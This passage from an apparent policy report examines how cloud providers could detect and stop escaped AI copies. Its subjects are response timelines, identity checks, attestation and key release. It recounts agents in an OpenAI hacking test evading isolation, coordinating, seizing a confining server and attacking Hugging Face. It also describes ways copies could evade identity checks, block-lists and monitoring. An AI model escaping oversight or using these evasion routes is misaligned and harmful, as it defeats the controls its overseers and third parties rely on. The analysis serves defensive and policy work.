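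Better security can also reduce what providers see. Leading AI companies often rent machines without the provider's software on them and restrict what the provider's staff can do there. This protects the companies from intruders elsewhere in the provider's cloud, but an escaped copy that rented the same product would have the same privacy.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of response time

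The July 2026 incident is the best available record of how quickly organisations stop AI agents that do something nobody asked for. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on several models, including an unreleased one trained to be unusually persistent. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

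The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report. Nanos and colleagues give the date when Hugging Face contained the intrusion. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and finds forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they decide the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over a shared server. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
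| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and rebuild their message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new security alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the test |
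| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the persistent model's family |
| 29 July | Staff find another version from that family and shut it down |

After the first clean-up, OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than two days later, just after midnight on 8 July. Staff had closed the weakness they knew about, and rebuilding the server had wiped the message board. But the people in charge of the response did not know how important the board was, although another team had noticed this kind of activity in May. They then restarted the same kind of test with much the same models, which found another way through.

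OpenAI began stopping the test more than 11 days after the agents returned to the internet. A population that doubled every three days would have grown about 15-fold in that time. Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI understood that there was an emergency. Even after the alert on Sunday, 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to make the first stops. Meanwhile, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine that was supposed to confine them.

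Hugging Face did better, containing the intrusion about two days after it began. But those two days fell mostly on a weekend, and the agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access on several clusters. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

The attack left a log of more than 17,000 actions, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. Hugging Face used AI models to work through the log in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

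OpenAI's shutdown also took time to complete. Ten days after it began, staff were still finding a version of the model that had received little traffic. OpenAI controlled the systems the model ran on, had trained the model and could read the agents' reasoning. A cloud provider looking for someone else's model would control the machines but lack the other two advantages, and a copy with little traffic would be easier to miss in a customer's account than on OpenAI's own systems.

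The record of what happened is incomplete. Wijk and colleagues say their data is missing a small fraction of the agents' messages and activity. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that further incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on a software repository, continued to emerge into September.

However, the incident was an easier case than an escape because the models stayed on servers that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could end the whole attack by stopping its own test. In one respect it was harder, since OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products.

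### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 27 June, OpenAI staff looked into an alert and saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI has since changed its procedure for the most severe alerts. Under the 30-minute rule, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show in time that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alarm was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert had counted as severe enough.

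The half hour starts when the alert reaches staff. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitor detecting something, so the whole process should take no more than about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. The company is also building tools to halt every test of one type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. It eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

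An hour would be fast enough even for copies that double every hour, because their average life has to stay below 1.4 hours. But this system depends on watching the model from the inside. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes a newer monitor that checks every fragment of text a model processes and needs about 20% more computing power. A cloud provider normally doesn't see any of that text.

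Providers would also find it much harder to pause activity before investigating it. OpenAI loses some research time when it pauses a test by mistake, but a provider that pauses a customer by mistake might take down a hospital's booking system. With the detector imagined earlier, a provider would wrongly pause 5,000 customers to catch ten copies. A 30-minute rule could work for well-documented complaints, such as one from an AI developer with evidence that its stolen weights went to a particular machine. For vaguer suspicions, slowing the machine or blocking large outgoing transfers would do less harm than pausing it.

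### Several providers at once

Hugging Face's clean-up protected its own systems but did not stop the agents at their source, and six days later they were still breaking into OpenAI's systems. The two companies were investigating the same agents without knowing it, even after Hugging Face had made the incident public and OpenAI, as a customer, had asked whether its data was safe. They made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

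Stopping copies spread over several clouds would require making many such connections quickly. Suppose that ten providers host equal numbers of copies, that nine agree to act on the same day, and that each of the nine finds 90% of the copies on its machines. Together they stop 81% of the copies. If the number of copies doubles every three days, the remaining 19% grow back to the original number in about a week.

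It would be worse for providers to act one after another than all at once, because copies that lose contact with the rest would have time to move. If the first provider to find a copy suspends the account immediately, it stops that copy but may alert the others, while waiting until every provider is ready lets the copies keep spreading. If the copies double every month, waiting a day allows little extra spread, but if they double every hour, the provider should act immediately and warn the other providers as it does so.

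Whether continuous takedowns can keep the number of copies down depends heavily on the copies that nobody reports. Suppose providers stop four copies in five within a day, but the fifth runs unnoticed for two months. The average copy then lasts almost 13 days. That is short enough if the number of copies would otherwise double every month, but about three times too long if it would double every three days. Finding the unnoticed copies sooner would shorten the average much more than speeding up suspensions from a day to an hour, which would barely change it.

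Providers could save time by agreeing in advance to suspend an account for a day when another provider reports it. This would need safeguards, because anyone who sent a convincing false warning could take a competitor offline, and an AI agent with a stolen staff login could do the same. The agreement would also cover only the providers that joined, and copies would have a strong reason to move to hosts that ignore complaints.

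## Would identity checks on customers expose an AI that rents machines?

An escaped copy that rents a server has to give the provider a name and a way to pay. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would make the provider check that name, but most existing proposals are aimed at organisations that train very large models or at Chinese companies that rent American chips, not at a copy on one rented server.

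### What a provider would have to do

Banks have long had to identify their customers, to make money laundering harder. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. A provider would have to identify each customer company and check its identity against government registries. It would also have to identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it.

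The provider would then ask what the customer wanted the machines for, keep records, and watch for use that didn't fit the answer. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile to the government, which could order the provider to cut them off. Unclear funding would be one warning sign, and a customer who couldn't explain it might lose access.

Egan and Heim wrote mainly about human organisations, but in a footnote they consider an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to replicate itself. They say providers should make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. An AI model isn't one, so a copy would have to borrow, steal or invent an identity.

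The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. Its text, in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), covers foreign customers' accounts of any size, including free trials and small virtual servers. Providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, email, phone number and payment details, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet. They would also record which internet addresses the customer used to manage the account, and when, and keep the identity records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

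Providers would need procedures for refusing, restricting or closing an account when they could not form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal has a large gap, because it exempts an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons", a term that includes citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the country. Providers would have to use reasonable diligence to check this, but once satisfied, they would have no further duties under the rule. A copy with a convincing American identity would therefore leave none of the records the rule requires for foreigners.

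### Where the law stands in December 2026

The United States does not appear to have a general rule in force requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. AGORA still listed the Commerce Department's rule as a proposal in a copy collected in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on AI training, but the identity checks rest on an earlier order, from January 2021. Industry support was also weak. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology-policy think tank, supported keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

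Congress has focused on China. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, regulate remote access to controlled chips as well as their shipment. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. The law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. The Act would leave BIS to decide which chips and customers to cover, so passing it would not by itself require anyone to check customers' identities.

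In November, BIS instead used its existing power over chip exports. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This gives operators a strong reason to find out where their customers are headquartered.

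"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 accelerator scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight each. One server would use about 1% of the limit, and servers rented by a copy posing as a French company wouldn't count towards it.

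Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors introduced it in June 2026, as the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would help providers that already suspect misuse, but it would not require them to look for it.

India has gone further than the United States. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres and cloud companies to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact details, their ownership, the internet addresses they use and their purpose in renting. Providers must keep the records for at least five years after a customer leaves. The order sets no minimum amount of computing power, so on paper it covers a single rented server. The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to those who develop,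 sell or use AI systems, and does not require cloud companies to identify everyone who rents an accelerator.

### Why a training threshold misses an escaped copy

Egan and Heim suggested applying their checks only to customers who used about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4. Their later comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), supported the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. A high threshold exempts nearly all customers, and providers can apply it using billing records, without looking at anyone's data.

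An escaped copy would take about a thousand years to reach it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for AI. A server with eight of them, working at 40% of full speed, performs

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second

In a year, the server would perform about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take the same server 200 years.

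The costs differ just as much. Rental prices vary between providers and change quickly, but at an assumed $3 an hour for each accelerator, the server costs about $17,500 a month. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4. They note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which already has to make sure the customer can pay. Someone renting a single server can often order it online with a card, without speaking to anyone.

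If a regulator lowered the threshold enough to catch this server within its first month, it would also catch every business that ran a similar server for a month. The threshold would have to be below 10^22 operations, more than 10,000 times lower than the one in the executive order.

Egan and Heim left inference out of their proposal, so they did not claim to have solved this. But they suggested combining their scheme with the broader identity checks envisaged in the 2021 order, so that everyone would face light checks and customers above the threshold would face thorough ones. The light checks are the ones that matter for escaped copies. A regulator could limit them to people renting accelerators, which would exempt the many cloud customers who only host a website or store files.

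### Could a model pass the checks?

RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, includes tests of whether AI models can pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Its 20 families of tasks cover four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of a protected system, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The models could start servers at cloud providers, but they struggled to pass KYC checks.

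Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. Allowing ten attempts is generous if a provider locks out an applicant after two failures, but more realistic if the applicant can try ten providers that don't share information about applicants.

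Those models are now more than a year and a half old, so their difficulties with identity checks are not good evidence about current models. The replication experiments that Palisade and the University of Toronto group published in 2026 don't show whether current models can pass these checks, because the agents broke into machines instead of renting them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts. So there is better evidence that agents can get round an identity check by taking over an existing account than that they can pass one.

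For now, getting money may be a bigger obstacle for an escaped AI than passing identity checks. Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's money-making test, and at the assumed price its $5,000 budget would rent an eight-accelerator server for less than nine days. A smaller model that fits on one accelerator would cost about $2,200 a month to run, which would be much easier to earn or steal.

### Ways round the checks

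The most obvious way for an AI copy to pass an identity check is to use someone else's name and documents. To prevent this, a provider has to confirm that the applicant is the person named, not just that the person exists. AI-generated faces and voices make this harder to do over the internet. Providers could also require payment from a bank account in the same name. The copy would then have to get past the bank's checks as well, or take over the victim's account without the victim noticing. The 2024 proposal would have made providers record a customer's cryptocurrency wallet, but that does little to identify who controls it. Requiring a bank payment would be stricter, but would make renting harder for honest customers who can't easily make one.

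A shell company, which does no real business, can hide who controls it. Egan and Heim describe how such companies have hindered the US Treasury's efforts against money laundering. They hoped a new rule requiring companies to report their beneficial owners from January 2024 would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials could investigate suspicious customers themselves. This is practical for the few companies that rent thousands of accelerators, but not for everyone who rents eight.

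Resellers buy computing power from a large provider and rent it to customers whom that provider never meets. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers ensure that their foreign resellers ran the same identity checks. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* explains that a provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days of learning that a reseller had not fixed problems the provider had identified. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it would grow about a thousandfold in those 30 days, so the provider would need the power to suspend individual machines in the meantime.

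Human helpers are the hardest case for identity checks. Someone with a genuine passport and bank account can open a cloud account and give the AI the password, for money, out of sympathy for the AI or because they think they are working for an ordinary company. The account would pass every check because the customer is real. The main protection is that the helper can be held responsible. Helpers who might go to prison will probably charge more, and investigators can question them afterwards. The risk of punishment does little to deter helpers who don't know they are working for an AI.

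Regulators also have to decide how to treat legitimate AI agents. A provider can't reject every customer that behaves like software, because businesses routinely use programs to start and stop servers. A more workable rule would let an agent rent machines only on behalf of a named person or company that accepts responsibility for those machines. The provider could ask that customer to confirm any large increase in rentals through a separate channel, such as a phone number on file. This would catch a copy that had taken over an agent's login details but not the customer's phone.

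Checking customers only when they open an account leaves another gap, because one verified customer could then start many servers. Egan and Heim propose that providers check again when a customer's use exceeds what it said it needed. For small customers, a provider could limit the number of servers and raise the limit as the customer proves more about itself. If each copy needed its own server, a thousand copies would need a thousand identities under a limit of one server per lightly checked account, but only 20 under a limit of 50.

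### Finding one customer behind several accounts

Customers have often evaded financial rules by splitting transactions. Once US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people spread their money over several accounts or days to stay below the limit. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run among several cloud companies to keep its use of each one below the threshold.

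Heim and Egan propose that providers compare their lists of customers who are approaching the threshold. To protect the privacy of customers who are on only one list, two providers could use private set intersection, a method that shows them only the entries their lists share. In a simple version, each provider scrambles its customers' tax numbers with a secret key and sends the results to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same doubly scrambled number on each. Neither provider can read the numbers that don't match.

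The method works only if the customer gives both providers the same tax number. A copy that uses a different stolen identity for each account produces no matches. Providers could also compare payment sources, phone numbers and internet addresses, since a copy may reuse those even when it changes identities.

Escaped copies are also easier to spread out than a training run. The machines in a training run normally have to exchange a lot of data, so developers prefer one large, closely connected cluster, and splitting the run slows it down. Escaped copies can each work alone, so spreading them across ten providers would slow them very little. A thousand of the eight-accelerator servers would together perform 10^26 operations in a year, but no provider would notice unless it could tell that the servers belonged together. The comparison would therefore have to include small customers, not just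 those near the threshold.

Competition law may complicate information sharing between cloud companies, because it restricts what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have said well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to be a problem. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance for cloud companies, or legal protection if guidance isn't enough.

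### Slower growth and better takedowns

Even a check that copies can eventually pass may slow them down. If the number of copies doubles every three days, a copy takes 4.3 days on average to make another. If obtaining a usable identity added ten days, that average would rise to 14.3 days and the doubling time to about ten. Defenders would then have two weeks, instead of four days, to find and stop the average copy before it makes another. This advantage disappears if the copies can buy stolen identities in bulk or break into machines instead of renting them.

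Customer records matter most after someone has found a copy. A provider can suspend a reported account without knowing the customer's real name, but the payment source, phone number and login addresses on file may lead to other accounts that nobody has reported. The 2024 proposal would have restricted access to these records but allowed this kind of search by letting American providers share threat information with one another.

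Suppose complaints expose a random 40% of the copies' accounts, and finding one account reveals every other account with the same identity or payment source. The table shows the share of accounts investigators would find and how long the copies would take to recover if their number doubles every three days.

| Accounts sharing an identity or payment source | Share of accounts found | Time for the copies to recover |
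|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | 40% | 2 days |
| 2 | 64% | 4 days |
| 5 | 92% | 11 days |
| 10 | 99.4% | 22 days |

If each account has a 60% chance of drawing no complaints, a group of five linked accounts has a 0.6^5, or about 8%, chance of escaping. The same complaints therefore lead to far more copies when the accounts share details that link them. Strict identity checks make new identities harder to get, so copies are more likely to reuse the ones they have, which makes them easier to find together. If new identities are easy to get, copies can use a different one each time, and the records won't connect them.

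Investigators still have to treat these links with care, because many unrelated people can share an internet address, and a stolen card leads to its owner's accounts as well as the thief's. One link is a good reason to look at an account more closely, and two or three independent links might justify suspending it for a day.

### Privacy and cost

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be cheap because it would apply to a handful of rich companies. Identity checks on everyone who rents an accelerator would cost more because they would cover far more customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Cloud companies have far fewer customers than banks, so their costs should be much lower, but small neoclouds would find them harder to bear than Amazon or Microsoft would.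 Students, small businesses and people without standard documents would face delays or refusals.

Identity-check rules also need enforcement. Regulators did little to enforce US bank reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 that year. If regulators neglected cloud rules in the same way, AI copies could rent from whichever providers checked least. Strict enforcement in one country could still push copies, and some privacy-minded customers, to providers elsewhere.

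Collecting identity documents creates a security risk. SemiAnalysis's testers were able to read other customers' data at some neoclouds, and a copy that broke into a provider's customer records could steal the identities it needed to open accounts elsewhere. The 2024 proposal called for safeguards such as encryption and limits on which employees could see the records. Providers could reduce the risk further by having a specialist company check the documents and keeping only that company's confirmation and the payment and login records that help link accounts.

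## Can remote attestation tell an authorised program from an escaped copy?

Remote attestation can show that a distant machine started up with particular software, but not that anyone authorised it to run. The attestation built into today's data-centre accelerators checks only the chip's firmware and settings, not the model. Attestation could still help with a recall. A provider could refuse to run programs that aren't on an approved list, or a developer could encrypt its weights and send the key only to machines that pass a check.

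### How an accelerator shows what it is running

NVIDIA keeps much of the design of its H100 accelerator secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how its security works from experiments, patents and the parts of NVIDIA's software that are public. Attestation on an H100 goes roughly like this:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip. The key is different for every chip and nobody can change it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.
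2. When the chip starts, a small built-in program that nobody can alter begins a series of checks on the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. The chip measures the firmware by calculating hashes, short numbers that change completely if even one bit of the input changes. It then combines some of these measurements with its secret key to make a second key for signing reports.
3. The party that wants proof, called the verifier, sends the chip a random number. The chip has to include this number in its answer, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
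4. The chip returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
5. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. If any hash doesn't match, the chip is not in the expected state.

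A customer can run the final checks or leave them to a cloud service that NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes. The process is identical for a single chip of the newer Blackwell generation, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything in a verified result, including the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure start-up is on, and whether debugging tools are enabled. Nothing in the list identifies the program or the AI model. An H100 running a bank's chatbot and an H100 running stolen weights could therefore produce the same result, apart from the chip's serial details and the random number.

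The server's main processor can supply some of what is missing. NVIDIA's protected mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor signs its own measurement of the software loaded when this virtual machine starts. A verifier can check this report together with the GPU's.

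But the processor measures only what the virtual machine contains when it starts. If that is an ordinary operating system, the measurement is the same whether the customer then downloads a weather model or an escaped AI. For the measurement to cover the model as well, someone has to build a start-up package that loads only weights with a particular hash and offers no other way to run code.

| What a verifier might want to know | Accelerator's report | Processor's report |
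|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Yes, for the accelerator | Yes, for the processor |
| Is the accelerator's firmware unaltered? | Yes | No |
| Which software did the virtual machine start with? | No | Yes |
| Which model is running? | No | Only if the start-up package allows no other |
| Did anyone authorise it, and for what purpose? | No | No |

Attestation is also harder for large models because they run on several accelerators at once. As *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains, a customer who rents several of NVIDIA's B300 chips can verify that the chips are in protected mode, but can't yet verify the software and routing tables that control the connections between them.

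Small copies may avoid attestation altogether. NVIDIA's system requires data-centre hardware, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that it doesn't work for someone renting a consumer Blackwell card. NVIDIA's system also doesn't show where a machine is, so that needs a separate check.

### Why a list of known escaped models would miss most copies

The simplest way to use attestation against escaped copies would be a block-list. Investigators would record the hash of each escaped model's weights file, and machines would not load any file with a matching hash.

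Exact matching works well for firmware. The reference values in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* are 384-bit hashes, so any change to the firmware produces a mismatch, which the verifier treats as a warning. A block-list allows any file that doesn't match to run, so an escaped AI, or a person helping it, only has to change the file slightly to get past it.

Changing the last bit of one weight in a 9-billion-parameter model has almost no effect on its output. There are 9 billion ways to do this, and each gives a file with a different hash. Changing two weights this way gives about 4 × 10^19 possible files, far too many to list.

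A check that measured how closely a file's weights resemble those of the escaped model would be harder to evade than a hash comparison. Rounding and small edits would leave a strong resemblance, though further training would weaken it. However, providers would have to inspect every customer's weights, and a match would still prove little if the model is open-weight. A block-list could still catch a copy of a stolen model whose weights haven't been disguised, and it would place very little burden on ordinary users.

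### What an approved list would cost

With an allow-list, machines run only programs and weights whose measurements are on the list. An altered copy of a stolen model therefore fails the check, even if nobody knows that the model has escaped or recognises the copy.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests something similar for treaties between countries. Protected hardware could run only code that both sides had approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. It could also confirm that a model under evaluation has the same weights as the one its developer uses. These checks are fairly practical when a few governments are checking a few important models.

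Allowing only approved programs is much less practical for a public cloud, because any change to a program gives it a new hash, which then needs approval. If 100,000 customers each updated their software once a week and each update took an hour to check, the provider would need 2,500 full-time reviewers. Researchers, who may change their code dozens of times a day, would find it almost impossible to work this way. Automatic review would be faster, but it would have to work out what unfamiliar code does, and it would wrongly approve some programs and wrongly reject others.

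A less burdensome list could cover only inference. The provider would approve a few widely used inference programs and set them to load only registered weights. Most businesses that use standard models would hardly notice. A company that trained its own version of a model would have to register each new version, and a student who wrote an inference program from scratch couldn't use it until someone approved it. The provider would also have to stop customers from running inference inside programs approved for something else. That would be difficult because those programs could include general programming languages like Python, which can run almost anything.

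Whoever kept the list of authorised programs would have a lot of power over what people could do with their computers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a programmable system for enforcing rules on AI chips. One possible rule is a category of "irrevocably allowed workloads", which would protect users from a later government that wanted to ban their work. The paper also discusses limiting cluster size as a minimal rule for small users. That limit would not affect most students and small companies, but it also wouldn't stop an escaped copy that needed only one server.

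Even a strict allow-list approves programs, not the people or agents using them. If it includes a popular open-weight model and a standard inference program, an escaped copy of that model can use both. The harness can run on another machine and send requests to the accelerator, as the Toronto worm's agent programs did, and the accelerator would still pass any check of its software.

The models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would also have passed attestation, because OpenAI had chosen to run them. The agents' actions were unauthorised, but attestation doesn't check behaviour.

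An allow-list is therefore most useful against stolen weights that no outside customer has permission to run. For open-weight models, the provider would have to approve each combination of customer, model and machine. That is close to an operating licence, and it depends on knowing who the customer is.

### What if a machine sends no report?

An escaped copy that can't pass a check might not answer it. The provider could treat silence as suspicious, but this works only if nearly everyone else answers.

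In the earlier example, a provider has 100,000 inference customers, ten of which are escaped copies. If 95% of the honest customers send valid reports and none of the copies do, about 5,000 honest customers will be without a valid report, along with the ten copies. A missing report is then no better at identifying copies than an alarm from the 95%-accurate detector. If 99.99% of honest customers send valid reports, only about ten will be without one, and the provider could easily investigate all 20 or so customers, including the copies.

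Until attestation is nearly universal, its absence is only weak evidence that a program is an escaped copy. In the meantime, a provider could require attestation just for certain services, such as renting eight or more accelerators.

### Encrypting the weights and controlling the key

A developer can also use attestation to control where its own model runs, by encrypting the weights and keeping the key on a separate server. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes how this works for software in protected virtual machines. To decrypt the model, a machine collects evidence from its processor and accelerator and sends it to a remote verifier. The verifier releases the key only if the evidence satisfies the owner's rules. The machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

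A thief who copies the encrypted file can't run it. An AI agent that copies its own encrypted file to a rented server can't run it either, unless that server meets the developer's rules.

The developer can later tell the verifier to stop releasing the key. Machines already running the model have the key and can continue, but they can't start the model again after a restart. If each machine restarts once a month, at evenly spread times, half will still be running the model after 15 days. A developer could shorten this delay by designing the software to ask for a new key every day.

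Withdrawing the key also prevents copies from spreading, because every new machine needs it. The copies that a shutdown misses would therefore decline in number as their machines restarted, whereas copies with ordinary, unlocked weights can soon replace the ones that were stopped.

All of this depends on the plain, unencrypted weights never leaving the protected machines. One plain file is enough to start a copy on any computer with enough memory, and that computer won't ask for a key. The plain weights could get out in several ways:

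- Someone could steal them before the developer encrypts them. The developer would have to protect every version that training leaves behind.
- An approved machine could leak them. The weights are in plain form in its protected memory, so a model that can run commands on the same virtual machine might be able to copy them out. A developer would be wise to run the harness somewhere else.
- An intruder could take over the verifier and add its own machine to the rules. A key server on the research cluster that OpenAI's agents took over in July would have been in danger.
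- The developer could publish them, in which case there is nothing left to lock.

Publication is by far the most common of these. The models that copied themselves in the Palisade and Toronto experiments were open-weight, so encrypting their weights would have done nothing. Key release can stop a closed model from escaping, but only if it is in place beforehand.

Some researchers want to build the restrictions into the hardware. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and controls what goes in and out. It could encrypt weights before they leave the device and allow only chosen devices to decrypt them. If a developer trained a model entirely on such devices, the unencrypted weights would never need to exist anywhere else. Barnett and colleagues give their lowest grade for technological readiness to models that run only on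 specific hardware.

Scher and Thiergart describe a less ambitious approach, which is to use strong security to keep weights inside one data centre and watch that data centre closely. This doesn't need new chips, but it limits where a developer can run its model.

Key release also creates a new way for honest customers to lose service. Intel's verification service checks the processor but relies on NVIDIA's service to check the accelerator, and it doesn't issue a result if NVIDIA's is unavailable. A hospital whose server restarted during such an outage might be unable to load its model. The developer could allow a grace period of a day or two, but an escaped copy on an approved machine would get the same grace period after the developer withdrew the key.

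### Confidential computing hides the customer from the provider

Key release depends on protected memory, which is part of confidential computing. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud provider never has. On recent NVIDIA accelerators, the protection extends to the chip and its connection to the processor, so the weights, the customer's questions and the model's answers stay hidden from the provider.

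Without this protection, an administrator of the server can read the accelerator's memory and many of its internal settings. To measure how much the protected mode hides, Gu and colleagues tried to read every setting that an H100 exposes to the host server. In protected mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, 0.02% returned another value, and the rest returned errors.

This would make it much harder to steal an AI company's weights through break-ins like those SemiAnalysis demonstrated at neoclouds, and would also protect the weights from dishonest staff at the provider.

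An escaped copy that rents a protected machine gets the same privacy, so the provider couldn't look inside even with a court order or good reason to suspect the customer. The copy wouldn't lose much speed either. *The Serialized Bridge* cites earlier research showing that inference that is mostly calculation runs at close to normal speed in protected mode on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, although work that moves a lot of data is slower.

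Confidential computing protects secrecy and prevents tampering, which makes an escaped copy harder to find, but the provider can still switch the machine off. Gu and colleagues point out that confidential computing does not guarantee that the machine will keep running, and whoever controls the host can interrupt it at any time.

This protection also makes it harder to investigate afterwards. Investigators who save an ordinary machine's memory may find the copy's plans, passwords and the addresses of other copies. From a protected machine, they would get only encrypted data. They would still have the billing and network records, and perhaps a few clues from the hardware. For example, Gu and colleagues found that the time taken by some large memory transfers could reveal their size. They recommended that NVIDIA hide this timing signal, which would improve customers' privacy but leave slightly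 less evidence for investigators.

Whether the protection does more good than harm depends on the model. For a closed model, preventing the theft of its weights probably matters more than being able to search for copies later. For an open-weight model, the weights are already public, so the protection only helps an escaped copy hide.

Providers could keep most of the benefit by attaching conditions to protected machines. They could offer these machines only to customers who had passed thorough identity checks, and could first ask for an attestation report showing that the machine had started with a known inference package. The provider would then know which program was running without seeing the customer's data. Large AI companies could easily meet such conditions, but a small clinic or newspaper that wrote its own software might lose privacy it had good reasons to want.

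### What physical access does to attestation

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the keys that sign the reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026; first disclosed in October 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain a signing key from an Intel processor that still had Intel's fully trusted status. The attacker could then use the key to produce valid reports for software that had no protection.

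The finding also affects NVIDIA's accelerators, because their protected mode relies on the processor. The researchers ran AI programs without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's check by using a genuine attestation from an accelerator in a different computer. Passing the check therefore did not guarantee that the attestation described the machine running the programs.

The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier research. A skilled hobbyist could afford it, whereas Scher and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand a well-funded government.

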